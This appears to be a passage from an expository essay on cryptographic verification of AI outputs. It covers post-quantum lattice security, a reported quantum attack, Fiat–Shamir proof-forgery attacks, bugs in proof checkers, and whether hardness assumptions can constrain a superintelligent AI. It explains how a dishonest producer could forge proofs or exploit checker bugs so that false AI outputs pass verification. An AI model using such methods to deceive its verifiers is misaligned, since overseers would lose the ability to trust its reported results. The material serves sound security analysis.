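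All three use structured lattices, whose algebraic regularity makes the schemes faster. In November 2026, Anthropic announced a quantum algorithm that exploits this regularity. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers who review such discoveries, explains that the attack has an advantage only when the degree, n, becomes very large. For lattices of a fixed rank, the running time is n^(O(log n)), which grows much more slowly than an exponential. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and increase the rank to gain security. Against even their smallest versions, the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, many more than older attacks need.

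CIRG expects improvements to the attack but still advises moving away from RSA, since a quantum computer could break RSA with far fewer resources. It recommends combining schemes that rely on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break them all, and designing systems so that a scheme is easy to replace. It also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices. These attacks run on ordinary computers and use the algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but they are only slightly faster than exponential.

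NIST's SLH-DSA signature standard relies only on hash functions, not lattices, and descends from Lamport's scheme. Its shortest signatures are 7,856 bytes, compared with 256 for a 2,048-bit RSA key, but a company that signs an AI system's replies could easily handle the extra data.

Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that a US executive order requires the most important systems to change their key-agreement methods by 2030 and their signature methods by 2031. The NSA suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that can't change yet. Longer keys make the number field sieve much slower, but they give little protection against Shor's algorithm.

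### Cheating without solving the hard problem

A producer may be able to cheat without solving the hard problem. *How to Prove False Statements* (2025), by Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov, describes an attack on proofs that use the Fiat–Shamir method, which replaces the verifier's random challenges with the output of a hash. The attack works on a standard proof system based on GKR, a method of chained sum-checks that some proofs of AI outputs also use, whereas earlier attacks of this kind needed proof systems that researchers had designed to fail.

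Suppose a program outputs two numbers, and the producer falsely claims that both are 0. The verifier treats the outputs as the values of a straight line at 0 and 1, and checks the line at a random point r. If the real outputs are 5 and 4, the line is 5 − x, which is 0 only at x = 5. With a large prime modulus, a random r is almost certainly not 5, so the check would expose the lie.

Under Fiat–Shamir, however, r is a hash, which a program can compute. The attackers wrote a program that works out r from its own input and then chooses outputs whose line passes through 0 at r. If r is 5, it outputs 5 and 4. The producer falsely claims the outputs are 0 and 0, but can follow the rest of the protocol honestly because its claim about the line at r is true.

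The attack works with any hash function, however strong. The three researchers also showed that they could rewrite any program so that it computes the same function but a false proof of a chosen output passes. A verifier therefore has to check how a program is written as well as what it computes. The producer needs some control over the program, so requiring a standard model architecture limits the attack, although the producer still chooses the weights.

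Later in 2025, Gal Arnon and Eylon Yogev's *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation* proposed a modified transformation that aims to block a broad family of such attacks. A verifier that chooses its own random challenges during a live exchange avoids these attacks, but the resulting proof convinces only that verifier.

Ordinary programming mistakes are more common. Quang Dao and colleagues reported in *Weak Fiat-Shamir Attacks on Modern Proof Systems* (2023) that 36 open-source implementations of 12 proof systems left part of the public information out of the hash. In 2018, Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company behind the digital currency Zcash, found that the currency's trusted setup had published values it should have withheld. Anyone who noticed could have forged proofs and created counterfeit money. The mistake came from a published paper, and other experts had overlooked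 it for years.

Exact checkers have bugs too. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues wrote in *Coq Coq Correct!* (2020) that people had found about one critical bug a year in Coq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. If one such bug lets a producer prove a contradiction, the producer can derive any statement from it, including the theorem the verifier asked for. Checking the proof with several independently written kernels helps, because a false proof then has to get past all of them.

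For an AI system good at finding software flaws, finding a bug in a proof checker may well be easier than factoring a 2,048-bit number. But such a bug is easier to recover from. Once it is fixed, the verifier can recheck the old proofs and see which ones fail. If someone learns to factor quickly, fixing the software won't reveal which old signatures are genuine.

### What physics can rule out

Some people argue that cryptography can constrain even a superintelligent AI, because certain problems would take any physically possible computer longer than the age of the universe to solve. The argument is correct for brute force. A 2,048-bit RSA number is the product of two primes of about 1,024 bits, and there are roughly 10³⁰⁵ primes up to that size. If every atom in the observable universe had tested a quadrillion primes a second since the Big Bang, together they would have tested about 10¹¹²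 of them.

Nobody has to factor the number by brute force. By the usual formula, the number field sieve needs only about 10³⁵ steps, and a quantum computer running Shor's algorithm might need a week. A physical limit on how many steps a computer can take doesn't show that factoring requires more steps than that. The claim that RSA is out of reach is therefore a conjecture that nobody will find a much better algorithm.

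For a few problems, mathematicians have proved that no fast algorithm exists. Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer proved that a circuit needs at least 10¹²⁵ gates to decide the truth of every statement of up to 610 symbols in a certain logical language. Even if each gate were the size of a proton, the circuit wouldn't fit in the known universe. But this problem has no quickly checkable certificates in general, so a producer that solved it would have no quick way to convince anyone that its answers were right. A trapdoor function needs a problem whose answers are easy to check, and no one has proved that any problem of that kind is hard.

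The conjectures therefore rest on failed attempts to refute them, and AI systems can now make many more attempts. Anthropic said it found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence that they are secure. CIRG has asked AI labs to report what they tried, which cryptosystems they failed to break and how much effort they spent. An attacker can easily prove success by publishing the factors or a forged signature, but a lab has no similar way to prove that its attack failed, so a verifier that relies on the failure has to trust the lab's account.
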